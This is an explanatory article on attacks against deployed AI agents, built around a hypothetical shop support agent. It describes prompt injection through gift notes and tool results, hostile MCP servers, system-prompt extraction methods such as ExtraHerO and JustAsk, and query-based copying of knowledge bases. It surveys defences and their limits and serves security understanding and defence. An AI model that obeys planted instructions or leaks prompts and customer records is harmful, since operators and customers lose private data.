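# Attacks on deployed AI agents to extract data from the services behind them

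## Deployed AI agents and the services behind them

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model's output can trigger actions as well as answer questions. A company that deploys one usually connects it to systems its staff would otherwise operate by hand, such as a customer database, document store, mailbox or payment service. The agent's software holds the logins to those systems while the agent answers people the company does not know or reads text that strangers wrote. An attacker may therefore be able to extract the contents of the database by getting the right text to the agent or compromising the software around it, without breaking into the database itself.

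An online shop might have a support agent that chats with customers on its website. The agent has three tools, which are functions it can call. Order lookup takes an order number or email address and returns the order record, with the buyer's name, address, items, delivery status and any notes. Help-article search returns passages from the shop's help pages. The third tool sends email from the shop's support address. The software logs in to the order database under a service account, an identity with its own permissions, and the shop has carelessly allowed that account to read every order.

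### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026), describes the cycle for the company's coding agent Codex, and a support agent can work in the same way. Suppose a customer writes that her parcel is late and asks whether she can still return it. The software assembles a list containing the system prompt (the shop's standing instructions, which customers normally never see), descriptions of the three tools, and then the customer's message. Each message has a role, which indicates how much weight its content should have. In OpenAI's interface, the roles from highest to lowest priority are system, developer, user and assistant. The model provider's server turns the whole list into one text, then converts that text into a single sequence of tokens, which are integers that each stand for a fragment of text.

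The model produces more tokens from this sequence. These form either a reply to the customer or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and fills in its arguments, here order lookup and the order number. The model cannot open the database, so the surrounding software reads the call, runs the query under the service account, appends the result to the sequence and sends the longer sequence back to the model. The model may then call help-article search for the returns policy, and the software fetches those passages and appends them too. Fetching text and adding it to the model's input is called retrieval. The loop stops when the model produces an ordinary message instead of another call.

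Everything the agent reads stays in the model's input until the history grows too long and a summary replaces it. When the customer writes again, the software resends the whole history, including tool results, so a sentence from a help article read at the second step is still in the input at the tenth.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026), a study of the software frameworks developers use to build agents, places the trust boundary between the model and the code that executes its calls. It treats the model as an untrusted planner working over text that may be hostile, whose calls have no effect until the software executes them with a real payment key, mailbox or database login. Software that executes whatever call the model writes gives the model's output the full authority of the service account.

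### Why instructions and data mix

Web developers faced a similar problem decades ago with SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a form and a badly written application passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by separating the command from the value, so the database engine never treats the value as a command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent fix, because a model only predicts the next token from the text so far, and nothing in that operation separates instructions from data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, gives the same explanation in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. Data and instructions reach the model through one channel, so whoever controls the data can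 supply instructions.

Developers use role labels to try to restore a boundary between the system prompt, user messages and tool results. Training teaches the model to give the system prompt more weight than a user's message, and to use tool results as information without obeying them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examined how well this learned tendency holds inside models. The study wrapped identical passages of web text in each of five role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell the labels apart from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the labels. It was then run on a conversation that included reasoning the open model gpt-oss-20b had written before answering. With correct labels, the classifier gave those passages an average probability of 85 per cent of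 being the model's own reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent with all labels removed and 85 per cent with the whole conversation labelled as user text. The classifier's result depended on the style of the writing and hardly at all on the labels.

The same measure also correlated with actual leaks. Across more than 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out secrets, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifier measured the least confusion about who was speaking to 70 per cent where it measured the most. Planted commands usually fail, though. In a separate test by the same researchers, plain ones succeeded at most 2 per cent of the time on every model except gpt-oss-20b, where they succeeded 26 per cent of the time. Training evidently makes models considerably more resistant, but it does not provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does, and an attacker can often try again.

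Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, traces every attack on tool use in 116 papers to one cause. The developer, operator and user should all outrank the outside environment, but text from the environment enters the model's input through tools as if it had authority. Chu was the only person classifying the papers, so the word "every" calls for some caution, but the explanation fits how the agent loop works.

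### What lies behind an agent

The shop's agent is a small one, and it still stands in front of a good deal more than the order table.

| Asset | What it holds | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The operator's rules, often with details of the tools | Refund limits, instructions on when to call a human |
| Document store | Whatever the operator has indexed for retrieval | Help articles, plus any internal notes filed with them |
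| Databases | Structured records | Names, addresses and purchases of all customers |
| Agent memory | Records from earlier sessions that the agent reads again | Past complaints, if the shop switches memory on |
| Mailbox | Stored messages and the right to send in the company's name | The support address |
| Keys and access tokens | Proof of permission for other systems | Logins for the order database, the mail service and the model provider |
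| Cloud account | The machines and storage on which the agent's software runs | The web server and whatever else the service account can open |

Unlike the rest, keys and tokens work without the agent. An access token is a string that proves a permission, and in most systems whoever holds it can use it. Six national cyber agencies from five countries, writing in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), warn that organisations leave such secrets unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or protect them poorly. A thief can then act under the agent's identity, and the logs look legitimate. The agencies also describe permissions that are too broad from the start, such as those of a calendar bot that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The shop's service account also has permissions that are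 too broad.

Chu distinguishes the current conversation from long-term memory stores that outlast it. These stores create a separate risk because text that reaches them can influence an unrelated session weeks later. Neither session alone contains evidence of both how the text was planted and what it did.

### Four positions for an attacker

The easiest position for an attacker to take is that of a user, since anyone who opens the shop's chat window controls the messages that the model receives under the user role. In direct prompt injection, a user's own message makes the agent break its operator's rules. A stranger might use it to obtain the system prompt, the internal notes in the document store, and other customers' orders, since the service account can read them all. The agent is then a confused deputy, a program that uses its own permissions for someone who lacks them. The attacker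 doesn't need a separate channel to extract the data, because the agent's reply appears in their own chat window. They could also use the email tool to send messages to third parties from the shop's real address.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in material the agent reads, without needing to talk to the agent. *What's in Your Agent's Context?* (2026) lists web pages, poisoned search results, downloaded documents and comments on software projects as examples of material that outsiders write and agents read. In the shop, an attacker could plant instructions in a gift note on a parcel, since order lookup returns the note with the order record, or in a customer comment under a help article, if the search indexes comments. The instructions take effect in someone else's session, and the person harmed is often the agent's legitimate user. The attacker can use them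 to reach whatever the agent can access in that session, including the whole order table, but cannot see the chat and so needs another way to get the data out.

Both kinds of injection differ from jailbreaking, which NIST defines as a direct attack meant to get round restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal to produce harmful material. The programmer Simon Willison, who did much to popularise the term "prompt injection" in 2022, argues for the distinction in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (Willison (2024)). The terms still overlap in use, and NIST itself treats a jailbreak as one thing an injection may carry. The difference matters for the shop because its agent could email a customer's address and purchase history to an attacker without producing any objectionable text, so a filter for harmful content would not stop it.

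A supplier provides the agent's tools or its model. Agents now get many tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to external tools and data. An MCP server offers the tools, and a third party often runs it. In the widely used design that *TrustShiftProbe* (2026) examines, the software adds each server's response directly to the single sequence the model reads, without verifying it. A supplier can affect the agent even before a tool runs. *MCP-ITP* (2026) considers an agent connected to one honest server and one hostile one. The hostile tool's description goes into the system prompt beside the honest descriptions and can influence how the agent uses the other tools. If the shop rents its help-article search from an outside vendor, that vendor receives every search query, writes text that the model reads in every conversation, and may be able to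 affect calls to order lookup, a tool it does not run. A model supplier has deeper influence over the agent, and NIST reports research in which backdoors hidden in a pre-trained model survived the customer's further training.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical case similar to the shop. An organisation adds a third-party scheduling component to a support agent that retrieves account information, and gives the component broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component, the agent keeps relying on its earlier authorisation decisions, and the attacker moves to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

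An outsider can bypass the model and attack the software that hosts it. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports a July 2026 search of public registries, code hosts and internet scanners that confirmed about 640 active MCP servers. The paper describes this as an undercount, because a scan in May had estimated more than 21,000 MCP-related endpoints. Some of the servers tested let anyone call their tools without a credential. If the shop's order lookup were on such a server, an attacker could query it directly, and the model's training would offer no protection. A flaw in the web server or a stolen token could also give the attacker access to the rest of the cloud account.

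*SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of the attack surface of AI agents, lists two further kinds of adversary. One is an insider who already has the configuration and the secrets. The other is an outside service that an attacker has taken over. Because the agent reads what the service returns, the attacker can in practice write part of the agent's input.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, argues that an attacker can steal private data through an agent that has access to the data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate externally. If the model may act on any instruction that reaches it, an attacker can plant text instructing it to fetch the data and send it away, and every step is a permitted use of a tool. He lists vulnerabilities, since fixed, from 2023 onwards in products from Microsoft, Google, GitHub, Slack and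 others.

The shop's agent has all three. Order lookup gives it access to private data, gift notes and comments expose it to untrusted content, and the email tool lets it send data out. The test therefore predicts that someone who has never opened the chat window could send a gift with a planted note, wait for the recipient to ask where the parcel is, and receive other customers' orders by email. This would not require a software bug in the ordinary sense. The test does not predict how often the attack would work.

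Removing any one of the three stops the attack. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, applies this idea to an email assistant. The assistant could process mail only from trusted senders, see only part of the inbox, or write only to approved recipients. The Forum acknowledges that such limits make an agent less useful. Most vendors on Willison's list chose to block the route by which data could leave. The shop could do the same by letting the email tool write only to the address on the customer's account.

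That would hamper whoever wrote the gift note but do much less against a dishonest customer. Willison was writing mainly for people who connect an assistant to their own data, where the user is the victim. In the shop the user may be the attacker, and the chat reply is already external communication, so the trifecta is complete even without the email tool. There it makes more sense to restrict access to private data, by having the software limit order lookup to the logged-in customer's own orders. Neither change would stop an outsider who had stolen the login to the order database.

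## Finding out an agent's hidden instructions and tools

A stranger who opens the shop's chat window does not know that the agent has an order lookup, which arguments the lookup takes, or when the agent calls in a human. This information is in text the model reads before the customer's first message, and a patient user can often get the model to reveal it. Security researchers call this system prompt extraction or prompt leakage. Attackers tend to do it early because they can use the information to find targets.

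The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, gave the problem its own entry in 2025, *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*. The entry gives the example of a prompt that names the type of database behind a tool, which helps an attacker aim an SQL injection at it. A bank's chatbot might have the daily transfer limit in its prompt. Other prompts describe user roles or contain the wording of a safeguard, such as a fixed refusal for anyone who asks about another user. In the shop, the tool descriptions would show that an email address alone is enough to fetch an order. A line forbidding the agent to discuss other customers' orders would help an attacker even more, because it suggests that the agent can open them.

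In 2026, OWASP expanded its entry on system prompt leakage and renamed it Hidden Context Exposure. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, the entry now covers tool descriptions, developer instructions and retrieved policy text as well as the system prompt. An attacker needs only the chat window to question the model about this material, whereas copying a whole document store takes more work. Attackers can also get prompts through a flaw in the surrounding software, as happened at the consultancy McKinsey.

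### What the attacker can observe

Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, write the attacker's situation as

y = f(LLM(x | θ))

Here x is the attacker's input, θ is the system prompt, and y is what the attacker sees. LLM(x | θ) is everything the model generates in response, including its reasoning and tool calls. The function f is the software between the model and the attacker, which passes on some of the output and drops the rest. In a plain chatbot, f changes nothing. In the shop, it drops the tool calls and delivers the reply. An agent that operates a graphical interface by clicking and typing shows only its actions.

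f can't add information about θ, and it usually loses some. An agent that chooses among ten buttons gives an observer at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, at each step, whereas one chat reply can contain the entire prompt. Li and colleagues tested the effect by having a model write its reasoning, tool calls and final answer in a fixed format, then deleting everything except the answer. An existing extraction attack then recovered less of the prompt.

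How much protection this gives depends on which actions the agent can take. An agent that can type into a text field can reveal about as much as one that replies in a chat window. Li and colleagues showed agents web pages containing a request for their instructions, and the agents typed them out. The shop's agent can reveal text in two ways, through chat replies and the body of an email.

### Rebuilding a prompt section by section

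Li and colleagues built ExtraHerO to attack the long, structured prompts that agents now have. They tested it on 150 system prompts at five levels of complexity. The simplest give the model a persona in about 100 tokens. The second level adds an output format or tools, the third adds multi-step logic, and the fourth adds defences against extraction. The fifth level uses real prompts, some around 4,000 tokens long, from public collections of leaks and from commercial services.

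ExtraHerO starts from a template of the sections such a prompt usually has. It produces a rough draft from a first round of questions, then improves the draft one section at a time. One model writes a question to the target. A second model uses the reply to revise the draft and write a note on what is still missing, which the first model uses to write its next question. Li and colleagues call these notes "text gradients", by analogy with the gradients used in numerical optimisation, though they involve no derivatives. Later questions include text recovered earlier, so each one looks like a continuation of what the target has already disclosed.

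An evaluator decides when to stop. After round i, it measures how much of the draft is new by computing |Tᵢ \ Tᵢ₋₁| / |Tᵢ₋₁|, where Tᵢ is the set of distinct tokens in the draft. If little is new and the notes have stopped changing, the section is finished. If the draft keeps gaining new tokens while the notes stay the same, the target is probably making things up, and the evaluator restarts the questioning from a different angle.

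ExtraHerO recovered the names of all three tools used by a fictional stock-control bot, and the rule that stock below ten units triggers a demand forecast and perhaps a new order. The extracted prompt also lists duties not in the original, such as regulatory compliance. It still earned a perfect score for structural keywords (tool names, domain terms, constraints), because that score counts how many of the original's keywords appear and does not penalise invented content.

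| Target | Keywords recovered by ExtraHerO | By the best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, average of 150 prompts | 31% | 20% |
| MobileAgent (phone) | 77% | 0% |
| AppAgent (phone) | 33% | 7% |
| BrowserUse (web) | 27% | 27% |
| SeeAct (web) | 4% | 0% |
| Agent-S (PC) | 35% | 9% |
| UFO (PC) | 17% | 3% |

The five earlier methods got almost nothing from most of the agents, so hiding the output defeats simple questioning. ExtraHerO averaged about 32 per cent over the six agents, practically the same as on the chatbot, although the two averages are only roughly comparable because the prompts differ. On a second measure, the similarity in meaning between the extracted and original prompts, Li and colleagues report that ExtraHerO beat earlier methods by 12.5 points on the chatbot and 12.2 on the agents. They also ran copies of each service on the extracted prompts. ExtraHerO's copies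 behaved more like the original than those built with earlier methods, by 2.3 points on the chatbot and 34.3 on the agents.

All of these targets ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so the percentages may not carry over to current models.

### Letting a coding agent do the asking

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.2-codex and Claude Opus 4.5, with a coding agent as the attacker. Their system, JustAsk, has a fixed list of 28 techniques, half of them single messages and half conversations over several turns. The agent learns which to use against each target by picking the technique s with the highest value of

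r̄ₛ + c √(ln N / nₛ)

where r̄ₛ is the technique's success rate so far, nₛ the number of times the agent has tried it, N the total number of attempts and c a constant, here √2. The second term is large for techniques the agent has hardly tried, so it doesn't settle too early on the first one that works. Each target gets at most 20 attempts.

The real system prompts of most commercial models aren't available to compare with extracted ones. Zheng and colleagues therefore counted an extraction as successful if the results of repeated attempts, both with the same technique and across techniques, had an average similarity of at least 0.7. By this measure, extraction succeeded on all 41 models they tested in January 2026. For 33 models, a single request to reflect on their own guidelines was enough, and the other eight required a longer conversation. Claude Opus 4.5 labeled a request posing as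 a compliance check manipulative, but later described its guidelines over five turns.

The figure of 100 per cent falls to 73 per cent at a threshold of 0.8 and to 46 per cent at 0.85. A more serious problem is that answers can agree without being accurate. Eleven of the 41 models named the wrong company as their developer, and six of those never named the right one under any technique. A model trained to give a stock description of itself will repeat it consistently whether or not it has a hidden prompt. Zheng and colleagues class 68 per cent of the extractions as weak, meaning basic identity and generic guidelines, and only 2 per cent as word for word.

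The evidence is stronger in the few cases where an extracted prompt can be checked against another copy. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, disclosed its own instructions on a plain request, then used extraction techniques to get those of its subagents, the helpers to which it hands parts of a task. The five prompts came to 6,973 tokens. Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and an outside group had already decompiled that package and published the prompts inside. The published prompt for the subagent that explores code matched the extracted version with a similarity of 0.94, and both versions ban creating, modifying or deleting files. This is good evidence that JustAsk can recover a real prompt, though extracting this one is less impressive because it was already on every user's computer.

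JustAsk's results matched the published source code of two other coding tools less closely, scoring 0.87 for Google's Gemini CLI and 0.67 for OpenAI's Codex CLI. In tests with a known prompt and three attempts, Raccoon, an older and cruder list of handwritten requests, scored much higher than JustAsk on DeepSeek V3 (0.95 against 0.75) and slightly lower on GPT-4o. JustAsk benefits more from choosing its techniques when it has more attempts. On Claude Sonnet 4, its score rose from 0.76 after three attempts to 0.89 after ten, while an agent that simply kept asking stayed at 0.80.

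### What an extracted prompt adds to a later attack

An attacker wants the prompt mostly for what comes next, and Li and colleagues propose a measure of that, adversarial utility. If θ′ is the extracted prompt and ASR the attack success rate,

adversarial utility(θ′) = ASR with θ′ − ASR without θ′

The later attack in the chatbot test was a prompt injection meant to make the bot print a set phrase. It worked 13.3 per cent of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7 per cent of the time with the one ExtraHerO extracted, a utility (gain in success rate) of 63.3 points. Prompts extracted by the earlier methods also helped, raising the success rate to between 40.7 and 70.7 per cent.

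The lowest of those figures is odd, because output2prompt had recovered only about 0.3 per cent of the keywords and the injection still gained 27 points from its text. The likely reason is that the two conditions used different wording. Without an extracted prompt, the attacker gave a blunt order to ignore earlier instructions. With one, the attacker used a gentler sentence and added the extracted text. Part of the 63 points therefore probably comes from the gentler sentence, and a run that paired it with an irrelevant prompt would show how much. The 36-point gap between output2prompt and ExtraHerO is better evidence of the extracted text's effect, since both used the same sentence. Even there, the returns diminish quickly, as the best earlier method had recovered a third as many keywords as ExtraHerO and came within six points of it. Li and colleagues say this is because an injection needs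 the main constraints but can work despite errors in the rest.

For the agents, the two conditions were worded more similarly, and the extracted prompt supplied the details of a specific tool call. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 30.5 points over earlier methods. The injection did less well on BrowserUse, but the extracted text revealed a tool for opening browser tabs, which the researchers used to redirect the agent to their own page. Someone who plants a gift note in the shop's order records would likewise benefit from knowing the email tool's exact name and arguments.

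### Whether the prompt should be secret at all

Li and colleagues call the system prompt a key piece of intellectual property that a competitor can use to copy a service at almost no cost. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) treats the protected parts of a prompt as sensitive assets and counts a paraphrase of them as a leak. According to *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026), an attacker may also find credentials and internal policies.

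OWASP takes the opposite position, that developers should not count on the prompt staying secret or rely on it to enforce security. It argues that a leaked prompt is a problem when developers have put passwords in it or relied on the model to enforce its permission rules. Users can also work out most of the rules by using the application and watching what it refuses. Zheng and colleagues also conclude that defenders should treat system prompts as effectively public.

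The dispute is partly about whether secrecy is achievable, and on that point the evidence favours OWASP. The simplest protection is an instruction not to disclose the prompt. In tests on four models by Zheng and colleagues, a one-line instruction lowered the average similarity of the extracted text from 0.72 to 0.68, and a long one describing every technique on their list lowered it to 0.59. Li and colleagues found that a similar instruction cut ExtraHerO's keyword recovery from 50 to 15 per cent but similarity only from 81 to 73, so much of the disagreement between the studies comes from how they measured extraction. Similarity is a lenient measure, since an empty report form with a note that the information was missing scored 83 in the stock-control example. The keyword result is therefore more encouraging for defenders, although nobody had tuned ExtraHerO against the instruction, as a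 real attacker would.

Putting a secret code in a system prompt makes it easy to tell whether a model has leaked it. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code into the system prompts of 363 models, with an order never to reveal it in any form, including translations, riddles and games. An AI agent steered by a researcher then tried to extract the code and succeeded with 296 of them. Well over half of the successes involved a switch to another language, so a filter that looks for suspicious English phrases would miss many of them. A single success counted as a leak, and many of the models were small or niche, so an operator can't infer from the result how often a particular model would leak. Fifty models had not yet given up the code, but this doesn't show that they can resist the attack.

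A model may leak a secret even if it always refuses to reveal it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes attacks on eight commercial models in which software reconstructed numbers in the model's input from its answers to ordinary, unrelated requests. The software recovered two-digit numbers almost perfectly and got four-digit numbers exactly right 82 per cent of the time. More capable models leaked more. In the notation above, y depends on θ even when y contains none of θ's text.

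For the shop, protecting the prompt would mean adding a non-disclosure instruction, checking replies for passages copied from the prompt, and watching for customers who keep probing. None of this takes much work, though an agent told to hide its rules may also refuse an honest customer who asks how refunds work. Following OWASP would mean not relying on the prompt to hold secrets or enforce limits. The logins would stay in the software, where the model never reads them. The refund limit would move into the code that pays refunds, so that persuading the model would not raise it, and the limit on order lookup would also move into the software. An attacker who then read the whole prompt would learn the names of three tools and some house style.

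Secrecy still has some value. If the shop sends refunds above a certain sum to a human, a dishonest customer who knows the sum can claim just under it, however strictly the code enforces the limit. The shop can reasonably try to keep that number secret, as it would with a human employee's instructions, provided it can afford the loss when the number gets out.

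## Copying a knowledge base through ordinary questions

The document store behind an agent may hold thousands of passages, while a system prompt runs to a few pages at most. A customer can copy much of the store by asking questions the agent is supposed to answer, because each answer that draws on the store reveals a little of it. Access rules normally determine which records a user may see, but don't limit how many one user may collect.

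The shop would lose little this way because anyone can already read its help pages, although losing the internal notes filed with them could do more harm. A company that sells access to what its documents contain has more to lose. *Connect the Dots* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a paid troubleshooting assistant that answers from a software vendor's private support tickets. A subscriber who copies enough of the tickets can connect them to an off-the-shelf model and offer the same service. Yao and colleagues built such substitutes from text they had extracted in tests. The best substitute's answers had a similarity of 0.699 to the original's, where 1 would mean identical.

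Users are often allowed to see every record in a knowledge base. In *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, Zang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a model to read the documentation of 4,626 tools that connect agents to knowledge sources. The documentation for 56 per cent of the tools described no restriction by document, row, field, user or role. The researchers also checked the code of 735 plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents, and found no such restriction in 76 per cent. The services behind these tools may still apply limits that neither check could detect.

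### Coverage, fidelity and the number of questions

Coverage is the share of the source's records that the attacker has recovered. Fidelity is how closely the recovered records match the originals in wording and meaning. An attacker who holds ten passages word for word from a large knowledge base has high fidelity but almost no coverage, while one who holds a vague summary of every passage has high coverage but low fidelity.

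An idealised case shows how coverage grows. Suppose a store holds 1,000 passages, each question returns three of them at random, and the agent repeats all three in its answer. One question misses a given passage with probability 1 − 3/1000, and q independent questions all miss it with probability (1 − 3/1000)^q. The expected coverage after q questions is therefore

1 − (1 − 3/1000)^q

On average, an attacker would have copied 26 per cent of the store after 100 questions, 45 per cent after 200, 78 per cent after 500 and 95 per cent after 1,000. If no passage were ever repeated, 334 questions would be enough to copy the whole store. Because of repeats, the average answer contains less than one new passage by the 500th question.

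Real retrieval usually returns more repeats than the idealised case. The software converts the question and every passage into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and returns the passages nearest to the question. A passage on a popular topic comes back repeatedly, while one on an obscure topic comes back only when a question is close to it. Qi, Sahu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*, had a model write random sentences and used them as questions. Because the sentences resembled one another, only 12 per cent of the items they retrieved were distinct. In the idealised case, 200 questions retrieve 600 items, of which about 75 per cent are distinct. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LeakDojo*, ran six published attacks for 200 questions each and found that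 the share of distinct items ranged from about 5 to nearly 90 per cent, depending on the attack and the document collection. The collections differ in size from the idealised store, so the comparison is loose.

### Steering the questions

Attackers therefore adjust their questions as they go. The early attack RAG-Thief, which Qi and colleagues test under the name CopyBreak, alternates between questions on new topics and questions that try to continue a passage it has obtained. IKEA keeps a list of topic words, asks natural-sounding questions about them, and favours words that have produced useful answers. *Pirates of the RAG* (2024) describes an automated attack that tries to maximise its estimate of how much of the store it has covered.

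Yao and colleagues argue that RAG-Thief and IKEA waste questions because they base each one mainly on the latest answer. If a support answer attributes a fault to an outside software package, RAG-Thief may then ask about the package, which the knowledge base doesn't cover. IKEA tends to ask about the same fault from several angles. Their own attack, RAGCrawler, builds a graph of everything the answers have mentioned and looks for gaps. If the graph links two faults to their fixes but has no fix for a third, RAGCrawler next asks how to fix the third.

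This approach comes from the mathematics of covering as much of a set as possible with a limited number of choices. At each step, the ideal attacker asks the question expected to reach the most new documents, given the answers so far. Yao and colleagues prove that this greedy rule achieves on average at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the coverage that the best possible strategy would reach with the same number of questions. A real attacker cannot see which documents the system retrieved and so cannot compute the expected gain. RAGCrawler estimates it from the growth of the graph, and the guarantee doesn't apply to the estimate. In tests on four document collections and four models, RAGCrawler covered 66.8 per cent of the documents on average within 1,000 questions, and 84.4 per cent at best. Yao and colleagues count a document as covered if the system retrieved it, so coverage may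 exceed what the answers disclosed.

Qi and colleagues got some of the same benefit more simply, by making each new question differ from the earlier ones. The share of distinct material in what IKEA retrieved rose from 24.5 to 35.5 per cent.

### When an agent chooses the tool

These attacks assume that the user's question goes straight to the search. In an agent, the model first makes a tool call, and Zang and colleagues describe two ways this can hinder an attacker. The agent may pick the wrong tool, such as a product-information tool for a question about refund rules, and the copy then mixes records from two sources. The agent may also shorten the question. A long description of symptoms can reach the tool as the single word "headache", so several carefully varied questions all fetch the same records.

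Their attack, ToolSiphon, answers each obstacle with a signal that shapes its questions. To reach the right tool, it looks for what sets that tool apart. It splits the descriptions of the target tool and of similar tools into short phrases, and scores each phrase c from the target's description by

m(c) = α(c) − β(c)

where α(c) is the phrase's similarity to the target's whole description and β(c) its highest similarity to any phrase from a competing tool. The questions then draw on the five phrases with the highest scores. If the attacker has no descriptions of the other tools, a model invents five plausible competitors and ToolSiphon uses those.

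To get past the shortening, ToolSiphon builds each new question around names, identifiers and field values from earlier answers. An agent is likely to keep these items when it shortens a question, because the search tool needs them. ToolSiphon also tracks how many items in each answer are new, and uses this to decide which earlier items to build on next.

Zang and colleagues tested ToolSiphon on agents with ten tools each: the target, two with similar functions and seven unrelated ones. Each target tool held 200 records, and ToolSiphon could ask 200 questions. It recovered an average of 74.3 per cent of the records when it had descriptions of the other tools and 66.3 per cent without them. With the descriptions, the recovered text scored 83.2 per cent for wording and 90.2 per cent for meaning.

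They also combined coverage and fidelity in one reconstruction score,

2C / (N + M)

where N is the number of records in the source and M the number the attacker has collected. To obtain C, they match each collected record with at most one original, rate each match by the geometric mean of its wording and meaning scores, and add up the ratings for the best possible matching. Duplicates and records from the wrong tool increase M without adding to C, so they lower the score.

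| Type of tool | Datasets | Score with other tools' descriptions | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning | Medical consultations, financial texts | 83.5% | 77.0% |
| Database lookup | Marketing emails, Pokémon | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Keyword search engine | Chinese statutes, texts on gender bias | 80.5% | 72.0% |

The strongest earlier attack was a version of IKEA that Zang and colleagues had given the same information about the tools. It recovered 47.0 per cent of the records with the descriptions, and found few new ones after 50 to 70 questions. To measure what each signal contributes, they also ran ToolSiphon on three of the datasets with parts switched off. Coverage was 16.7 per cent with neither signal and 29.0 per cent with the phrases alone. With only the items from earlier answers, coverage was 56.7 per cent, but the wording score was only about 24 per cent because much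 of the collected text came from other tools.

The 74.3 per cent figure is partly due to the small size of the sources. With 200 records and 200 questions, the idealised formula gives 63 per cent coverage if each question returns one random record, and 95 per cent if it returns three. Zang and colleagues also tried larger sources with the same 200 questions. Coverage held steady up to 500 records and declined at 700 and 1,000, since each answer can return only a limited amount. ToolSiphon's average reconstruction score also fell from 0.75 to 0.13 when the similar tools were replaced by two that had the same function as the target but different data. That would be a problem for an attacker who wants one particular source, but a competitor who only wants useful content could keep everything it extracted.

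Ordinary use copies a source much more slowly. On the medical tool, 200 health questions from a public set recovered 24 per cent of the records, and 200 expert-level medical questions recovered 41 per cent. Even 1,000 expert questions recovered only 53 per cent, whereas ToolSiphon recovered 82 per cent with 200 questions.

Zang and colleagues built private agents on three commercial platforms, OpenAI's GPTs, Coze and Dify, to see whether their results depended on their own test software. They gave the agents the same tools and instructed them to withhold source files and offer a summary to anyone who asked for the files. ToolSiphon worked on all three platforms, though less well on GPTs for some of the datasets.

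### How well the defences held

Zang and colleagues' tests of defences suggest why such instructions don't stop the copying. A filter for words such as "copy" and "repeat" cut ToolSiphon's coverage only from 82 to 77 per cent of the medical records and from 59 to 58 per cent of the marketing emails, because the attack doesn't need those words. Asking GPT-5.1 to judge whether each question was an extraction attempt worked better, but much still got through because the questions look harmless one at a time. The most effective general defence was an instruction in the system prompt to reject extraction requests, but ToolSiphon still covered 58 per cent of the medical records, 42 per cent of the emails and 63 per cent of the statutes.

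Qi and colleagues compared four defences for retrieval systems against six attacks. Five of the attacks attach an explicit command to repeat the retrieved text. The sixth, IKEA, uses questions that a curious user might ask.

| Defence | What it does | What it stops | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query block | A model rejects questions that look like extraction | Nearly all questions with an explicit command | IKEA |
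| Similarity threshold | The search drops passages that match the question poorly | Attacks with unnatural or random questions | IKEA and CopyBreak, unless the threshold is high |
| System block | The system prompt forbids revealing raw or private text | Most attacks with an explicit command | IKEA, to a large extent |
| Summary | The model summarises the passages and gives only what the answer needs | Word-for-word copying by all six attacks | Facts that survive in the summary |

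The similarity threshold is the clearest example of how a defence can harm honest users. Questions from IKEA and CopyBreak typically had a similarity of about 0.4 to the passages they retrieved, compared with about 0.2 for attacks that optimise their questions mathematically. A threshold of 0.3 therefore hampers the mathematical attacks but has little effect on the other two. Raising it to between 0.5 and 0.7 stops nearly all the attacks, but also prevents the system from finding many of the passages honest users need.

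Zhang and colleagues found that a summarising step substantially reduced leakage but made answers less faithful to the documents. Across the systems they tested, more faithful answers tended to come with more leakage, as one would expect, since an agent that relies closely on its sources also reveals more of them.

IKEA's questions look harmless, but they recover little of the original wording. On Chinese and Vietnamese medical data, Qi and colleagues found almost no word-for-word overlap between the answers IKEA obtained and the source, while attacks with explicit commands reproduced much or nearly all of the text they retrieved. An owner who mainly wants to protect the wording, as a publisher might, could accept that, but it would not help a company whose value lies in the facts.

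Attackers can also evade defences that look for suspicious questions by changing their wording. Zhang and colleagues found that one such detector cut leakage from the six published attacks to 2 per cent of the theoretical maximum or less, and for most of them to below 1 per cent. They then replaced the blunt commands with ones that presented the copying as part of a harmless reasoning task. With the detector still running, the best combination leaked 59.6 per cent. A second check, which blocked replies that overlapped too much with the retrieved passages, reduced this to 26.5 per cent. Testing only the published attacks would have made the detector look close to a complete solution.

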